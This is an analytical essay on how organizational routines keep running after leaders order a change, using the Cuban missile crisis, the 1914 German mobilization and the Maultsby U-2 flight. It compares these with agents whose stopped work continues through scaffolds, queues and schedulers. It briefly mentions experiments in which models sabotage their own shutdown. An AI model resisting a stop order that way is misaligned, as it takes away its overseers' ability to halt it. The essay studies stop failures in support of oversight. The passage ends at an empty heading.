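# Standard operating procedures that keep running after leaders order a change: the Cuban missile crisis and AI agent systems

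## What it means for a procedure to outlast an order

A standard operating procedure, or SOP, is a fixed and rehearsed way of doing a recurring task. A trigger such as a calendar date, an alarm or the arrival of a form starts it, so nobody decides each time whether to do it. Large organizations depend on SOPs to coordinate many people. A pilot can take off at six only if the mechanics, the fuel crew and the tower have each done their part without waiting for him to explain it, and they can do that because they did the same thing yesterday. But SOPs are slow to change, because people have drilled them, written them into manuals and built other procedures on top of them. Until somebody changes an SOP, the next trigger will start it again.

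Leaders can therefore find their organization still doing something days after they called it off. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made this a central idea of his organizational process model, which treats government action as the output of organizations running their procedures, and he applied it to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. AI agents now raise a similar puzzle. Researchers have begun to measure what agents do after a user stops them, and have found that some of the work continues. Whether this is what happened in 1962 or only resembles it depends on exactly what "continues" means.

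### The thirteen days

In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. The missiles were meant to deter another invasion after the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs, according to the U.S. State Department's history page *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. From Cuba, 90 miles off Florida, they could reach most of the continental United States, as the *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* notes. Soviet officials repeatedly denied that the missiles were there, but on October 14 an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites under construction. The National Archives' *Cuban Missile Crisis* page dates the thirteen days of the crisis from October 16 to October 28. President Kennedy spent the first of those days arguing in private with a small group of advisers.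 The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike and then an invasion; others wanted a stern warning. Kennedy chose a middle course and on October 22 announced a naval blockade of Cuba. His government called it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally presupposes a state of war.

Over the next few days some Soviet ships turned back, and the Navy stopped others, found no offensive weapons and let them through. American forces went to DEFCON 2, the alert level one step short of war. On October 26 Khrushchev sent a long letter suggesting he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter the next day added a demand that American Jupiter missiles leave Turkey. The same day, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba, and another U-2 strayed over Siberia. Kennedy answered only the first letter, while his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told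 the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be leaving soon anyway. On October 28 Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. The blockade lasted until November 20, when the Soviets had agreed to remove their bombers too, and the Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

The State Department says the crisis played out mainly at the level of the White House and the Kremlin, with "relatively little input" from the bureaucracies that usually shape foreign policy. That fairly describes who made the decisions, but it leaves out the organizations that carried them out. Every order went to a navy, an air force, a missile unit or an intelligence service, and each of these already had people working on tasks begun before October 16. The crisis is a good place to look for procedures that outlast orders because the dozen men running it could change their minds much faster than these organizations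 could change what they were doing.

### Late actions and correction lag

A *late action* is one that takes effect under the old instructions after leaders have ordered a change. The *correction lag* is the time between that order and the last late action. If a shop manager cancels a product at nine on Monday and the last delivery of it arrives at ten on Thursday, the lag is three days and one hour, and every delivery of it after the cancellation is a late action.

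Correction lag starts when someone gives an order, so a machine that keeps running because nobody tried to stop it has no correction lag. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, recounts an accident at a subway station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the foot of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The failure was grave, but it was a missing order, because the escalator had a working stop button that nobody pressed during those twenty minutes.

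It is just as easy to stop the clock too late. A chemical plant holds heat, pressure and half-reacted material, and an abrupt halt can release all of it at once, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set sequence. The plant is visibly still running during the shutdown, but the operators are already carrying out the new order, so their shutdown steps should not be counted as late actions.

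### Four reasons for a late action

Suppose a grocery manager decides at nine on a Monday morning to stop selling a brand of oat milk. The oat milk can keep turning up for four different reasons.

Suppose a shop manager decides to stop selling a product. She tells her staff to clear the shelf and her buyer to place no more orders. But years ago her predecessor arranged a standing order with the wholesaler, who delivers twelve cartons every Thursday without anyone at the shop having to ask. Nobody mentions the standing order, because nobody thinks of it as ordering, so the cartons keep arriving. This is an *uncovered procedure*: a routine that continues because no order named it, or because nobody understood the order to include it. The second half of the definition matters because people often honestly disagree about what an order covers, such as whether "stop selling it" applies to the café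 counter, where the staff pour the product into coffee. The lag has no upper limit, because the deliveries continue until somebody notices the cartons and works out where they come from.

Suppose she does remember the standing order and writes to the wholesaler on Monday at noon. Her message sits in a shared inbox until the clerk comes back on Friday, so Thursday's van sets out as usual. The cause is *delivery delay*, the time an order takes to reach the person or program that is acting. It includes the time the order spends at each desk along the way and any time spent checking that it is genuine. Unlike an uncovered procedure, this delay ends by itself when the clerk reads the message.

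At eight that morning, an hour before the manager decided to cancel, the shop posted six hundred vouchers for half-price oat milk. When they arrive on Tuesday, everyone concerned will know about the cancellation, but nobody can get the vouchers back. They were *past recall*, meaning that the action had begun and those in charge could no longer call it off. This differs from delivery delay because the point of no return came before the manager's decision. If the shop had posted the vouchers at ten, while an order given at nine was still making its way through the building, a faster message would have stopped them, and the delay would be to blame. Customers would receive the same vouchers in both cases, so only the times distinguish them.

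The man who stocks the shelves reads the manager's note on Monday and understands it. At six on Tuesday he sees a gap on the shelf and fills it with oat milk from the stockroom, as he has every morning for four years. He *received the order but did not follow it*; he still acted by the old procedure. In a more excusable case, he may take the note to mean that the shop will buy no more oat milk and should sell off what it has, because that is how the shop has always dropped a product. He then believes he is carrying out the order, but he has interpreted it according to the old routine.

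Deliberate refusal is different from all four. A cashier who thinks the manager is wrong and keeps a few cartons under the counter for her regulars has considered the order and rejected it, whereas the stocker was following a routine. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since a customer who sees oat milk on sale can't tell why it is there. One has to find out what the person knew, when they knew it, and what they would have done on an ordinary day. Habit is enough to explain an act that matches it exactly, but probably not one that took extra effort or concealment. This is only a presumption, since a person can also refuse by carrying on as usual.

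### Why the reason matters

Each reason calls for its own repair, and a repair meant for one of them does little for the others.

| Reason | How to recognize it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered procedure | The order did not name the routine, and those running it did not take it to apply | A list of everything now running; orders that name the result to prevent, and not only the task to stop |
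| Delivery delay | The action could still have stopped when leaders gave the order, but the order arrived too late | A shorter route for orders; a check for new orders just before acting |
| Past recall | Nobody could have stopped the action even at the moment of the order | A waiting period before the irreversible step; otherwise, repairing the damage |
| Received but not followed | The actor had the order and acted as on any other day | Retraining; removing the trigger; a barrier at the place where the act happens |
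| Deliberate refusal (not a lag in the procedure) | The actor weighed the order and chose against it | Discipline, persuasion, or a second look at the order |

If the manager loses her temper with the staff over Thursday's cartons, she will make them more anxious and still get twelve more cartons next Thursday. Faster e-mail would not have brought back the coupons. A locked stockroom would have stopped the stocker whether or not he remembered the note. It would also have slowed the cashier down, which is a reason to use barriers when a manager can't tell habit from defiance.

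The reason also determines who is to blame. In the cases of the standing order, the unread message and the posted coupons, nobody disobeyed. The stocker is a doubtful case, because the manager did not get what she ordered but he did not mean to defy her. Only the cashier did. People describing large organizations tend to confuse these cases and treat a late action as evidence that the generals, or the clerks, were out of control. This confusion is unfair, and in a confrontation between states it is also dangerous, because an adversary who sees the aircraft or the ship has to guess the intention behind it with even less information than the customer looking at the shelf.

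### What an agent system is

A language model by itself only writes text. Joshi (2026) explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that someone has to build an ordinary program around the model for it to do anything else. The program sends the model a request, performs any actions requested in the model's answer, returns the results to the model, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. Joshi calls this program the harness, but this report uses another common name, the *scaffold*. A model's request for an action is a *tool call*. An *agent system* consists of the model, the scaffold, and any other software that lets them act in steps on files, accounts and programs. In Perez's example, a model asked to send an e-mail only produces a request, and the sending depends on the program that holds the account.

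Suppose the grocery's manager asks such a system to find out what is running low and e-mail the wholesaler an order. The scaffold sends the model her message, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call to read the stock file. The scaffold checks that its rules permit this, reads the file, and includes the contents in its next request to the model. The model then writes a second tool call, containing an e-mail that asks for twelve cartons of oat milk, among other things. The scaffold may pause for the manager's approval. It then passes the e-mail to the mail service and reports to the model that the message has been sent. The model writes a closing sentence, and the scaffold returns control to the manager. Joshi calls everything from the manager's message to the return of control a turn, and each request to the model, with the tool runs that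 follow it, a step.

Two other parts of the system affect lag, the *queue* and the *scheduler*. While the turn is running, the manager may type "leave out the oat milk". The model cannot read this while it is writing a reply, so the scaffold puts the message in the queue and, depending on its design, delivers it at the next step or holds it until the next turn. If the e-mail goes out in the current step, the correction arrives too late. The scheduler is a program that starts tasks at set times or on set events. The manager later has it repeat the task every Monday at seven. From then on, turns begin without anyone typing anything, quite possibly when nobody is in the building.

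### Does an agent system show the same lag?

The grocery's four troubles fit this description. In the first, the manager stops the agent, but the Monday entry stays in the scheduler because her Stop button applied only to the current turn. In the second, her correction waits in the queue while the agent orders the milk. In the third, the e-mail has already reached the wholesaler. In the fourth, the model has her correction in its context but still orders the oat milk, because its standing instructions are to keep the shelf full.

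There is some evidence that real systems behave this way. In each of three runs, Joshi interrupted his own scaffold four seconds into a thirty-second command. The scaffold immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and did its work. That is a correction lag of about 26 seconds, though the evidence comes from one private program tested by its own builder. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an acknowledged cancellation shows only that one component accepted or attempted it. Work already handed to queues, triggers or remote services may still take effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) measured several agent frameworks (ready-made scaffolds for developers) and found that cancellations and timeouts can leave work running. It calls the everyday gap "latent" because, on realistic tasks, current models mostly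 make their consequential tool calls one at a time, which leaves less work under way when the stop comes.

Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly eighty percent of those there was no stop at all, so most such incidents resemble the escalator more than the standing order. Perez also discusses experiments in which models sabotage their own shutdown, which he separates from the more ordinary ways a stop can fail. In the terms used here, those experiments raise the question of refusal and belong with the cashier.

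Timestamped logs can show whether agent systems keep acting under old instructions after an order to change, and for how long. It is harder to tell whether they do so for the same reasons that procedures did in 1962, because the same late e-mail can come from a forgotten schedule, a slow queue, a message already sent, or a model that read the correction and wrote the e-mail anyway. If the reasons match, some of what governments learned about correcting their own routines may apply to software, but there is little to learn if only the delay is similar.

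## How Allison's organizational process model explains persistent routines

Allison's organizational process model began as a criticism of how people explain foreign policy. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) wrote that specialists and newspaper readers alike explain what a government did by asking what it was trying to achieve. They might say, for example, that the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba to narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons. He called this way of thinking Model I, the rational policy model, now better known as the rational actor model. It treats a government as one person who looks over the options and picks the best. Allison thought this a useful shorthand for many purposes, but it leaves out the people who carried out the decision, such as those who drove the trucks and poured the concrete.

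Allison offered two alternatives to treating a government as a single person. Model III, the governmental politics model, treats it as several people. Presidents, ministers and generals want different things and bargain over them, and the policy is the result, even if none of them wanted it. Model II, the organizational process model, treats a government as a set of large organizations that follow routines. The Soviets, for example, built their Cuban missile sites in a characteristic pattern. They may have had sound engineering reasons, but *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) points out that Model II suggests another explanation, which is that the builders were carrying out a bureaucratic routine.

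Allison imagined someone watching chess on a screen that shows the moves but not who makes them. The viewer would naturally assume that a single player was following a plan. After several games, though, he might suspect that a loose alliance of departments was moving the pieces, and that one department used the same attack with the king's rook and bishop every time because it was the attack it knew.

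### What Model II claims

Allison published the model in full in 1969 and expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. He calls what a government does *organizational output*. When Chinese soldiers fired on United Nations troops in Korea in 1950, privates were obeying lieutenants, lieutenants were obeying captains, and all of them were fighting as the Chinese army had taught them. China's leaders decided to enter the war, but they did not decide most of what their soldiers did in it. They could not have entered it without an army that was already equipped, trained and able to get to Korea. In Allison's view, routines therefore supply leaders' options as well as the actions that follow. Routines also supply the information leaders receive, so other people have settled much of how a problem is defined before it reaches them.

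No leader can attend to everything, so governments divide problems and assign the parts to different organizations. Allison calls these *factored problems*. Dividing them also gives each organization a good deal of discretion over its part. The organization then recruits people who care about that part, promotes those who handle it well, and hears mostly from others with the same concerns, so its priorities become narrow and stable.

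A single SOP accomplishes little, so fighting a battle takes many of them, rehearsed together. Allison calls such a cluster a *program*, in the sense "both of drama and computers". A theater manager can choose among the plays the company has rehearsed, but can't get a new one at two hours' notice. A computer program, once started, carries out its instructions whether or not they still make sense. The list of programs an organization has ready is its *repertoire*, which Allison says is always short.

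Organizations also practice what Allison calls *uncertainty avoidance*. They make agreements with neighboring organizations about budgets and areas of responsibility, rather than try to work out the odds of everything that might happen. Where they can't make an agreement, as with an enemy, they prepare for a standard scenario. For example, the U.S. Tactical Air Command designed its planes and trained its pilots for combat with enemy aircraft. It was more likely to be needed to support ground troops in a limited war such as Vietnam, but this had little effect on the scenario.

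The model therefore explains what an organization does at time *t* by what it did at *t* − 1, and predicts that its behavior at *t* + 1 will differ only marginally from what it does now. Next year's budget, for example, will be this year's with small adjustments. Allison does allow for sharper breaks, but the conditions that make them more likely are little help to a president who wants a change the same day. Sharper breaks are more likely when money is suddenly plentiful, when it has been short for years, or when a disaster discredits the old procedures and outsiders bring in new people.

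In Allison's model, leaders still decide which organization will run which program, and where. A government can therefore change direction sharply while every organization in it keeps doing what it has always done. But leaders have to choose from the programs these organizations already have.

### Simon, March and Cyert

Very little of Allison's model was new. Herbert Simon had argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that people cannot examine every alternative or foresee every consequence, so they have to rely on simpler rules, an idea now called *bounded rationality*. Simon and James March developed it into a theory of organizations in 1958. Richard Cyert and March applied it to business firms in 1963, and Allison took from them much of his account of how organizations avoid uncertainty, search for solutions and live with conflicting goals. His own contribution was to apply a theory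 of firms and offices to armies and foreign ministries.

Simon viewed routines favorably. He compared them to habit, which frees a person to attend to whatever is new in a situation, and cited fire companies and football teams as groups that train themselves to react without stopping to think. Bendor and Hammond observe that Allison's chapter on the missile crisis takes the opposite view. In nearly every episode, the permanent bureaucracy mishandles things and the president has to rescue the situation.

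Bendor and Hammond trace the difference between Simon's and Allison's views of organizations to their starting points. Simon compares an organization with the limited individuals who would otherwise have to do the work alone, so the organization looks good. Allison begins with Model I, so he compares organizations with an imaginary decision maker who knows everything. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States would have done in October 1962 if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot. It surely would have been unable to mount a blockade. Routines may still respond slowly to new orders, but leaders who complain about this should not wish to be without them.

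### From routines to slow correction

Allison does not set out a step-by-step argument that orders will fail to change what an organization is doing. The materials for one are all there, however, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A government acts only through its organizations, so leaders can change what it does only by changing what they do.
2. Organizations carry out complex actions by running programs that they rehearsed in advance.
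3. Nobody can change a program substantially in the particular situation in which it is running.
4. Therefore an order that calls for something outside the repertoire will not promptly change what the organization does.

Allison's conclusion does not apply to orders that call for an existing routine, so it is narrower than the popular idea that bureaucracies ignore orders. Stopping can itself be a routine. Some organizations rehearse it as carefully as the action, as a chemical plant does with its shutdown sequence. Model II should then predict a short correction lag where people have rehearsed stopping, and a long one where stopping or turning around would be new and complicated. Allison does not draw this distinction, but I think the model needs it.

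### Do leaders simply choose?

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), the political scientist Stephen Krasner attacked the idea that organizations limit leaders' control over results. He argued that the president picks the heads of the large agencies, decides who has access to him, and can move tasks from one agency to another. In his view, an agency makes its own policy only when the president isn't paying attention, and what the president pays attention to depends on his values. Krasner also thought the idea was bad for democracy, because punishing officials at the polls for what the government does makes no sense if they can blame the bureaucracy.

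The worry about democracy is a reason to dislike Allison's conclusion, but it is not evidence against it. Krasner raises a more serious objection about large changes when he asks where President Nixon's visit to China came from if behavior today is only marginally different from behavior yesterday. Allison can reply that leaders are free to choose among programs, and that a state visit is a program like any other. This answers the objection, but the forecasting rule then applies to each organization separately and is no longer much help in predicting the direction of the government as a whole.

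Krasner also says that programs are "fungible", meaning that a president can have them broken down into their separate SOPs and recombined, which directly contradicts the third premise. But he grants that this takes time and effort. That concession matters much more for how long an old procedure keeps running than for who makes American foreign policy. By the end of the article, he finds Allison more convincing on how governments carry out policies than on how they form them. He says that even a president who gave the blockade nearly all his time had exceptional difficulty controlling events.

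Robert Art, another early critic, argued in 1973 that senior officials often share a "mindset". Bendor and Hammond report his example of the American interventions in Korea and the Dominican Republic, where the president's advisers agreed unanimously to use force once they saw that nothing less would work. Art asked what bargaining could explain when everyone agreed. This is a good objection to Model III but a weaker one to Model II, because even a unanimous cabinet needs an army to carry out its decision, and the army has the same repertoire whether or not the advisers agree.

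### Do simple rules make simple organizations?

Bendor and Hammond accept that people in organizations follow fairly simple rules, but they describe six ways these rules can produce complex or unpredictable behavior.

One of their examples comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. When the game is repeated, a player using the Tit for Tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Such a player hardly behaves like an inflexible bureaucrat, since it stops cooperating after one round with someone who always cheats but cooperates forever with a friendly player.

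Another example needs only arithmetic. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by 3.7, and repeat:

*x*(next) = 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the values never settle down. Each value depends only on the one before, with no randomness, yet "tomorrow will be much like today" is a poor forecast. Similarly, each chess piece has only a few legal moves, but together they allow more games than anyone could ever play, so chess is an odd metaphor for a theory about narrow constraints.

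They add that organizations can be smarter than their members. Officials can work on different parts of a problem at once, and separate teams can back each other up, as when the U.S. Navy had several teams develop the same component for the Polaris missile. If each of *n* independent teams succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 94 percent for four teams that each have an even chance.

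These are good objections to the forecasting rule, but they are weaker against the claim that procedures outlast orders. The wandering number is unpredictable, but it also doesn't respond to instructions. Tit for Tat responds within one round because the other player's last move is an input to the rule. A routine will respond to a leader just as quickly if checking for new orders is one of its steps. Without that step, even a routine as intricate as chess can continue despite new orders.

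Redundancy like that of the Polaris teams makes it more likely that something gets done, even when a leader has just forbidden it. If a leader orders twenty units to stop and each independently has a 5 percent chance of carrying on, the chance that at least one carries on is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

### Do routines change themselves?

Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland raised a different difficulty in a 2003 article on routines as a source of flexibility and change. They distinguish the general idea of a routine, its *ostensive* aspect, from what people do each time they carry it out, its *performative* aspect, and argue that people change a routine by performing it. For example, a company may have one idea of how it hires people, but every hiring goes a little differently. Someone replaces an in-person interview with a video call because the candidate is abroad, it works, and after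 a while video calls become the company's usual practice.

Allison had said that routines evolve as organizations meet new problems, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. How fast they evolve is a harder question, because a variation becomes a new routine through repetition. A company that hires every week has plenty of chances to repeat one, while a general staff may rehearse its mobilization every year but carry it out once in a generation. Feldman and Pentland show that the people carrying out a routine can depart from the script. An organization that trusts them to do so may correct itself faster than its manuals suggest, but the same freedom lets them continue something the leader thought he had stopped.

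### How well does the evidence fit?

In 1992, David Welch reviewed two decades of work with Models II and III. He thought the models had been tested too little to justify their fame, and he doubted that the evidence fitted Model II as well as its reputation suggested. Historians have since corrected some of the episodes Allison relied on. But even with the facts as Allison had them, the model makes it too easy to attribute any delay to a routine.

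The discovery of the missiles is one example. On October 4 the committee that directed U-2 flights decided to send one over western Cuba, but the successful flight didn't take place until October 14. Allison attributed the ten-day delay mainly to a quarrel between the Air Force and the CIA over who should fly the mission. Krasner reviewed the same account and found only five days of quarreling. An attempted flight on October 9 had apparently failed when the engine lost power, and after that the weather was bad.

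Bendor and Hammond suggest a stricter test of Model II, which is to check whether one could have predicted which rule people would apply. Finding a rule that fits the action afterward is not enough, since large organizations have so many rules that one of them will usually fit. Few of Allison's episodes come with such a prediction. They show that Model II can produce plausible explanations, which has some value, but not that those explanations are right.

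Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow revised the book in 1999, rewriting the history using the White House tapes and newly available Soviet material. They also renamed Model II the organizational behavior model and said more about organizational culture and the capabilities organizations create, which brings the model closer to Simon. They still inferred today's actions from yesterday's routines.

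### "It cannot be done"

The explanation depends mostly on the third premise, that nobody can substantially change a program in the moment. The missile crisis provides one fairly direct test of it. In the first week, Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether the Air Force could destroy the missiles in a limited, "surgical" strike. The planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed about 500 sorties, although, as Krasner notes, there were only about 40 known missile sites. Air Force manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so the planners assumed that the Soviets might move them just before an attack. The general in charge would not promise complete success, and Kennedy settled on the blockade.

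In the second week, civilian experts examined the Air Force's classification of the missiles as mobile and found that moving one took six days. The Air Force drew up a limited strike after all, and the advisers added it to their list of options. The program changed in about a week, once people outside the Air Force had questioned the classification. It is unclear how much the original mistake mattered. Krasner points out that Kennedy had other reasons to prefer a blockade, including his reluctance to launch a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor.

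The most famous test took place in Berlin on August 1, 1914. That afternoon Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilize. Its war plan sent most of the army west to defeat France first, while a much smaller force held off Russia. Soon afterwards the German ambassador in London telegraphed what seemed to be a British offer to keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. The Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to march the whole army east instead. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that trying would produce an armed mob without supplies. The Kaiser told him that Moltke's uncle, who had defeated France in 1870, would have given a different answer.

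If Moltke was right, his answer illustrates the third premise well. Allison used the same crisis from the Russian side, where he thought the Tsar could choose only between full mobilization and none, because his army had no program for a partial one. But General Hermann von Staab, who had run the railway section of the German General Staff, took Moltke's answer as an insult to his department. After the war he published a book, with timetables, to show that the railways could have carried four of the seven western armies to the eastern front by August 15. The General Staff's repertoire had also included a separate plan for a deployment in the east, which the staff stopped updating only in 1913.

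Staab had a reputation to defend and several years to work out his calculations, and his plan was never tested. Still, his claim does not quite contradict Moltke's. Moltke may well have been right that he could not turn the whole army around that night without chaos, and Staab may have been right that the railways could have turned most of it around in two weeks. If so, the program could be changed, but with a correction lag of about two weeks, which is a very long time at the start of a war. Moltke also had a strategic reason to resist, since he did not want to march against Russia with the French army intact behind him. Experts can find it convenient to say "it cannot be done" when they think it should not be done, so his answer may have reflected some refusal as well as routine.

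Nobody tested this, because the British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, and late that evening the Kaiser told Moltke to go ahead in the west.

By then the Kaiser had already tried to stop one part of the plan. A division based at Trier was due to seize Luxembourg's railways, and he had an aide send it an order to halt, bypassing Moltke. A small advance party still crossed the border at about seven o'clock and occupied a railway station. About half an hour later, more soldiers drove up, explained that there had been a mistake, and took the party back to Germany. This looks like an ordinary, short delay in delivering the order, since the army could obey orders to halt and return as soon as they arrived. It occupied Luxembourg the next day, under the renewed order to go west.

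The story supports the narrower conclusion over the popular one. The army needed perhaps half an hour to recall a few soldiers, but by Staab's own figures it needed two weeks to send most of its forces in a new direction.

In a 1986 article on organizational routines and the causes of war, Jack Levy asked why such plans were so rigid, why the planners had allowed themselves so few alternatives, and why political leaders left the plans alone. A timetable explains why a change on August 1 would have been difficult, but not why the staff had dropped the eastern plan the year before, or why the Kaiser had nobody but Moltke to ask about the trains. Kennedy's advisers got a second opinion on the missiles within about a week, while the Kaiser got one on the trains, from Staab, only after Germany had lost the war and he had lost his throne.

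## Flights and missile tests in October 1962 that no order had stopped

Early on October 27, 1962, an American spy plane took off from Alaska on a routine flight toward the North Pole. By noon Soviet fighters were chasing it over Siberia, and neither President Kennedy nor anyone else in the White House knew it had taken off. A day earlier the Air Force had test-fired an intercontinental missile from California, apparently also without anyone in Washington knowing. The Kaiser and Moltke, by contrast, both knew the German army was moving when they disagreed about whether it could turn around.

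### Why a U-2 was flying to the North Pole

In autumn 1962, the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and the United States monitored the tests by collecting the dust that drifted north. Under Project Star Dust, U-2 pilots flew to a fixed point such as the North Pole, caught dust on filter paper, filled a few bottles with air and flew home. According to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, pilots had already flown 42 of these missions that month from Eielson Air Force Base, near Fairbanks, and only six had brought back radioactive material.

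The flights were run by the 4080th Strategic Wing, which was also flying U-2s over Cuba. The wing was part of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles. The flights needed so little attention from senior officers that the wing's commander, Colonel John Des Portes, did not know a plane had gone to the Pole on October 27. He found out when SAC headquarters telephoned to ask what the plane was doing over Russia, according to the National Security Archive (2008), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents.

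### How Maultsby strayed over Siberia

The pilot was Captain Charles Maultsby. The journalist Michael Dobbs (2008) reconstructed his flight from declassified records, interviews and Maultsby's unpublished journals. Maultsby took off at midnight in Alaska, which was 4 a.m. in Washington, and was due back in seven hours and fifty minutes. (All flight times here are Washington times.) A rescue plane accompanied him as far as Alaska's north coast. He then navigated by the stars, because a compass is useless near the Pole. He carried cards showing where the stars should be at each point on his route. About halfway to the Pole, the northern lights became so bright that he could hardly tell one star from another. He held his course, turned around at what he thought was the Pole, and headed for what he thought was Alaska.

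At about noon, when he should have been landing, he crossed the Soviet coast more than a thousand miles off course. At least six MiG fighters took off from two airfields to shoot him down. They could climb to about 60,000 feet, and he was at 70,000.

The rescue crew asked Maultsby over the radio what stars he could see, and he told them that Orion was just left of the plane's nose, which suggested he was flying south. Back at Eielson, the navigator who had planned the flight saw the sun coming up and asked whether Maultsby could see it. He couldn't, so he had to be hundreds of miles west of Alaska. They told him to turn left. A stranger who knew his call sign kept telling him to turn right, deeper into the Soviet Union, and did not answer when Maultsby challenged him with a code. Maultsby was about 300 miles inside Soviet territory when he picked up a local radio station playing balalaika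 music. He turned until the station was behind him and Orion was off his right wingtip.

SAC could have told him where he was. American listening posts were intercepting Soviet air defense radio traffic, and officers at SAC headquarters in Nebraska were plotting his track and those of the MiGs on a screen. They withheld the details because a precise warning might have shown the Soviets that the Americans could read their traffic.

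At 1:28 p.m., with twelve minutes of fuel left, Maultsby shut down his engine and began to glide. He landed at 2:25 on an ice strip at Kotzebue, in western Alaska, after ten hours and twenty-five minutes in the air.

### Nuclear missiles on the escort planes

When the MiGs following Maultsby turned toward Alaska, SAC asked for fighters to protect him, and two F-102 interceptors took off from Galena, in the west of the state. Earlier that week, technicians there had replaced the F-102s' conventional weapons with nuclear missiles because the Pentagon had raised the alert level to DEFCON 3. The squadron always did this at that level, to prepare for fleets of Soviet bombers, and nobody had decided that fighters escorting a lost spy plane should carry nuclear weapons.

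Only the president could authorize the use of these missiles, but Dobbs points out that an F-102 pilot, alone in his cockpit, could fire one by pressing a few buttons. One of the two pilots, Lieutenant Leon Schmutz, was 26 and not long out of flight school. On the way up he wondered what he would do if he met the MiGs, because the missiles were his only defense. The F-102s found Maultsby over Alaska and guided him to Kotzebue.

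The technicians loaded the missiles promptly, as the new alert order required. The order was short but set off a long program, and people who give such an order may have only part of the program in mind. The sampling flight, by contrast, was a peacetime routine. Each procedure made sense to the people who ran it, but nobody had considered what might happen if both ran on the same morning on opposite sides of the Bering Strait.

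### "Some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word"

General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, was on a golf course when he heard, at about 12:30 by Dobbs's chronology, that the plane was over Soviet territory. The news took more than an hour longer to reach Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, who was meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* record him announcing that a U-2 was lost off Alaska and that he must tell the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, at once. He left the room at 1:41, telephoned Kennedy at 1:45 and returned at 1:46. Maultsby had shut down his engine seventeen minutes before the call to Kennedy, so the chase was over before anyone with the authority to call Moscow had heard about it.

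Recollections of that afternoon may be unreliable. Air Force general David Burchinal said in 1975 that McNamara ran out yelling that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the National Security Archive notes that the two governments installed the hotline only after the crisis.

Roger Hilsman, the State Department's chief of intelligence, told Kennedy that both sides had sent up fighters. By Hilsman's account, he expected an outburst, but Kennedy gave a short, bitter laugh and said, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word."

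The remark has become famous as a summary of how large organizations behave, but it describes a delay in delivering orders, and Maultsby had received every instruction his superiors sent him. Unless somebody had ordered the sampling flights to stop, there was no order for him to miss. He was angry about the remark for years and told his wife he wished "that S.O.B." had been sitting in his lap during the flight.

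### Had anyone ordered the flights to stop?

Almost certainly, nobody had ordered a halt to the U-2 air-sampling flights before Maultsby's flight on October 27. Dobbs, who interviewed SAC staff, writes that nobody at its headquarters had considered suspending them. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 26* show the Chiefs discussing the blockade, the invasion plans and night reconnaissance the day before Maultsby's flight, with no mention of air sampling. That is weak evidence by itself, because the notes are a brief summary made in 1976. Better evidence is that McNamara ordered the cancellation of all U-2 sampling flights on October 27, which he would hardly have needed to do if an earlier order had already grounded them.

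The record still has gaps. McNamara demanded a full report on the incident, but the Air Force had not published one by 2008. SAC's own history of the crisis does not cover the flight, according to Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*. An order from earlier in October to stop the flights could still turn up, but historians would then have to explain why SAC kept flying the missions openly, one after another.

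Kennedy's officials were generally careful with U-2s. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) reports that Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, barred them from flying directly over Cuba from September 10 because they feared an incident, and that the White House reversed the ban on October 9. It also describes how closely Kennedy followed reconnaissance once the crisis began. He wanted Colonel Ralph Steakley, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Reconnaissance Center, to be within three rings of a telephone at all times. On the morning of October 27, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called from the White House to report that it had authorized eight flights and would have eight more in the afternoon. The State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* shows that Kennedy personally held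 up a night mission over Cuba later that day.

The White House was counting flights over Cuba, but nobody had told it that planes were also flying to the Pole on a regular schedule. If the month's 42 earlier missions were evenly spaced, pilots had flown about eighteen of them since the crisis began on October 16. Kennedy and McNamara had become much more cautious, but their orders dealt with particular ships, planes and weapons. No order mentioned the sampling flights, which makes them an uncovered procedure. Model II would also predict that a unit that flew to the Pole last week will fly there again unless told otherwise.

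### The second plane

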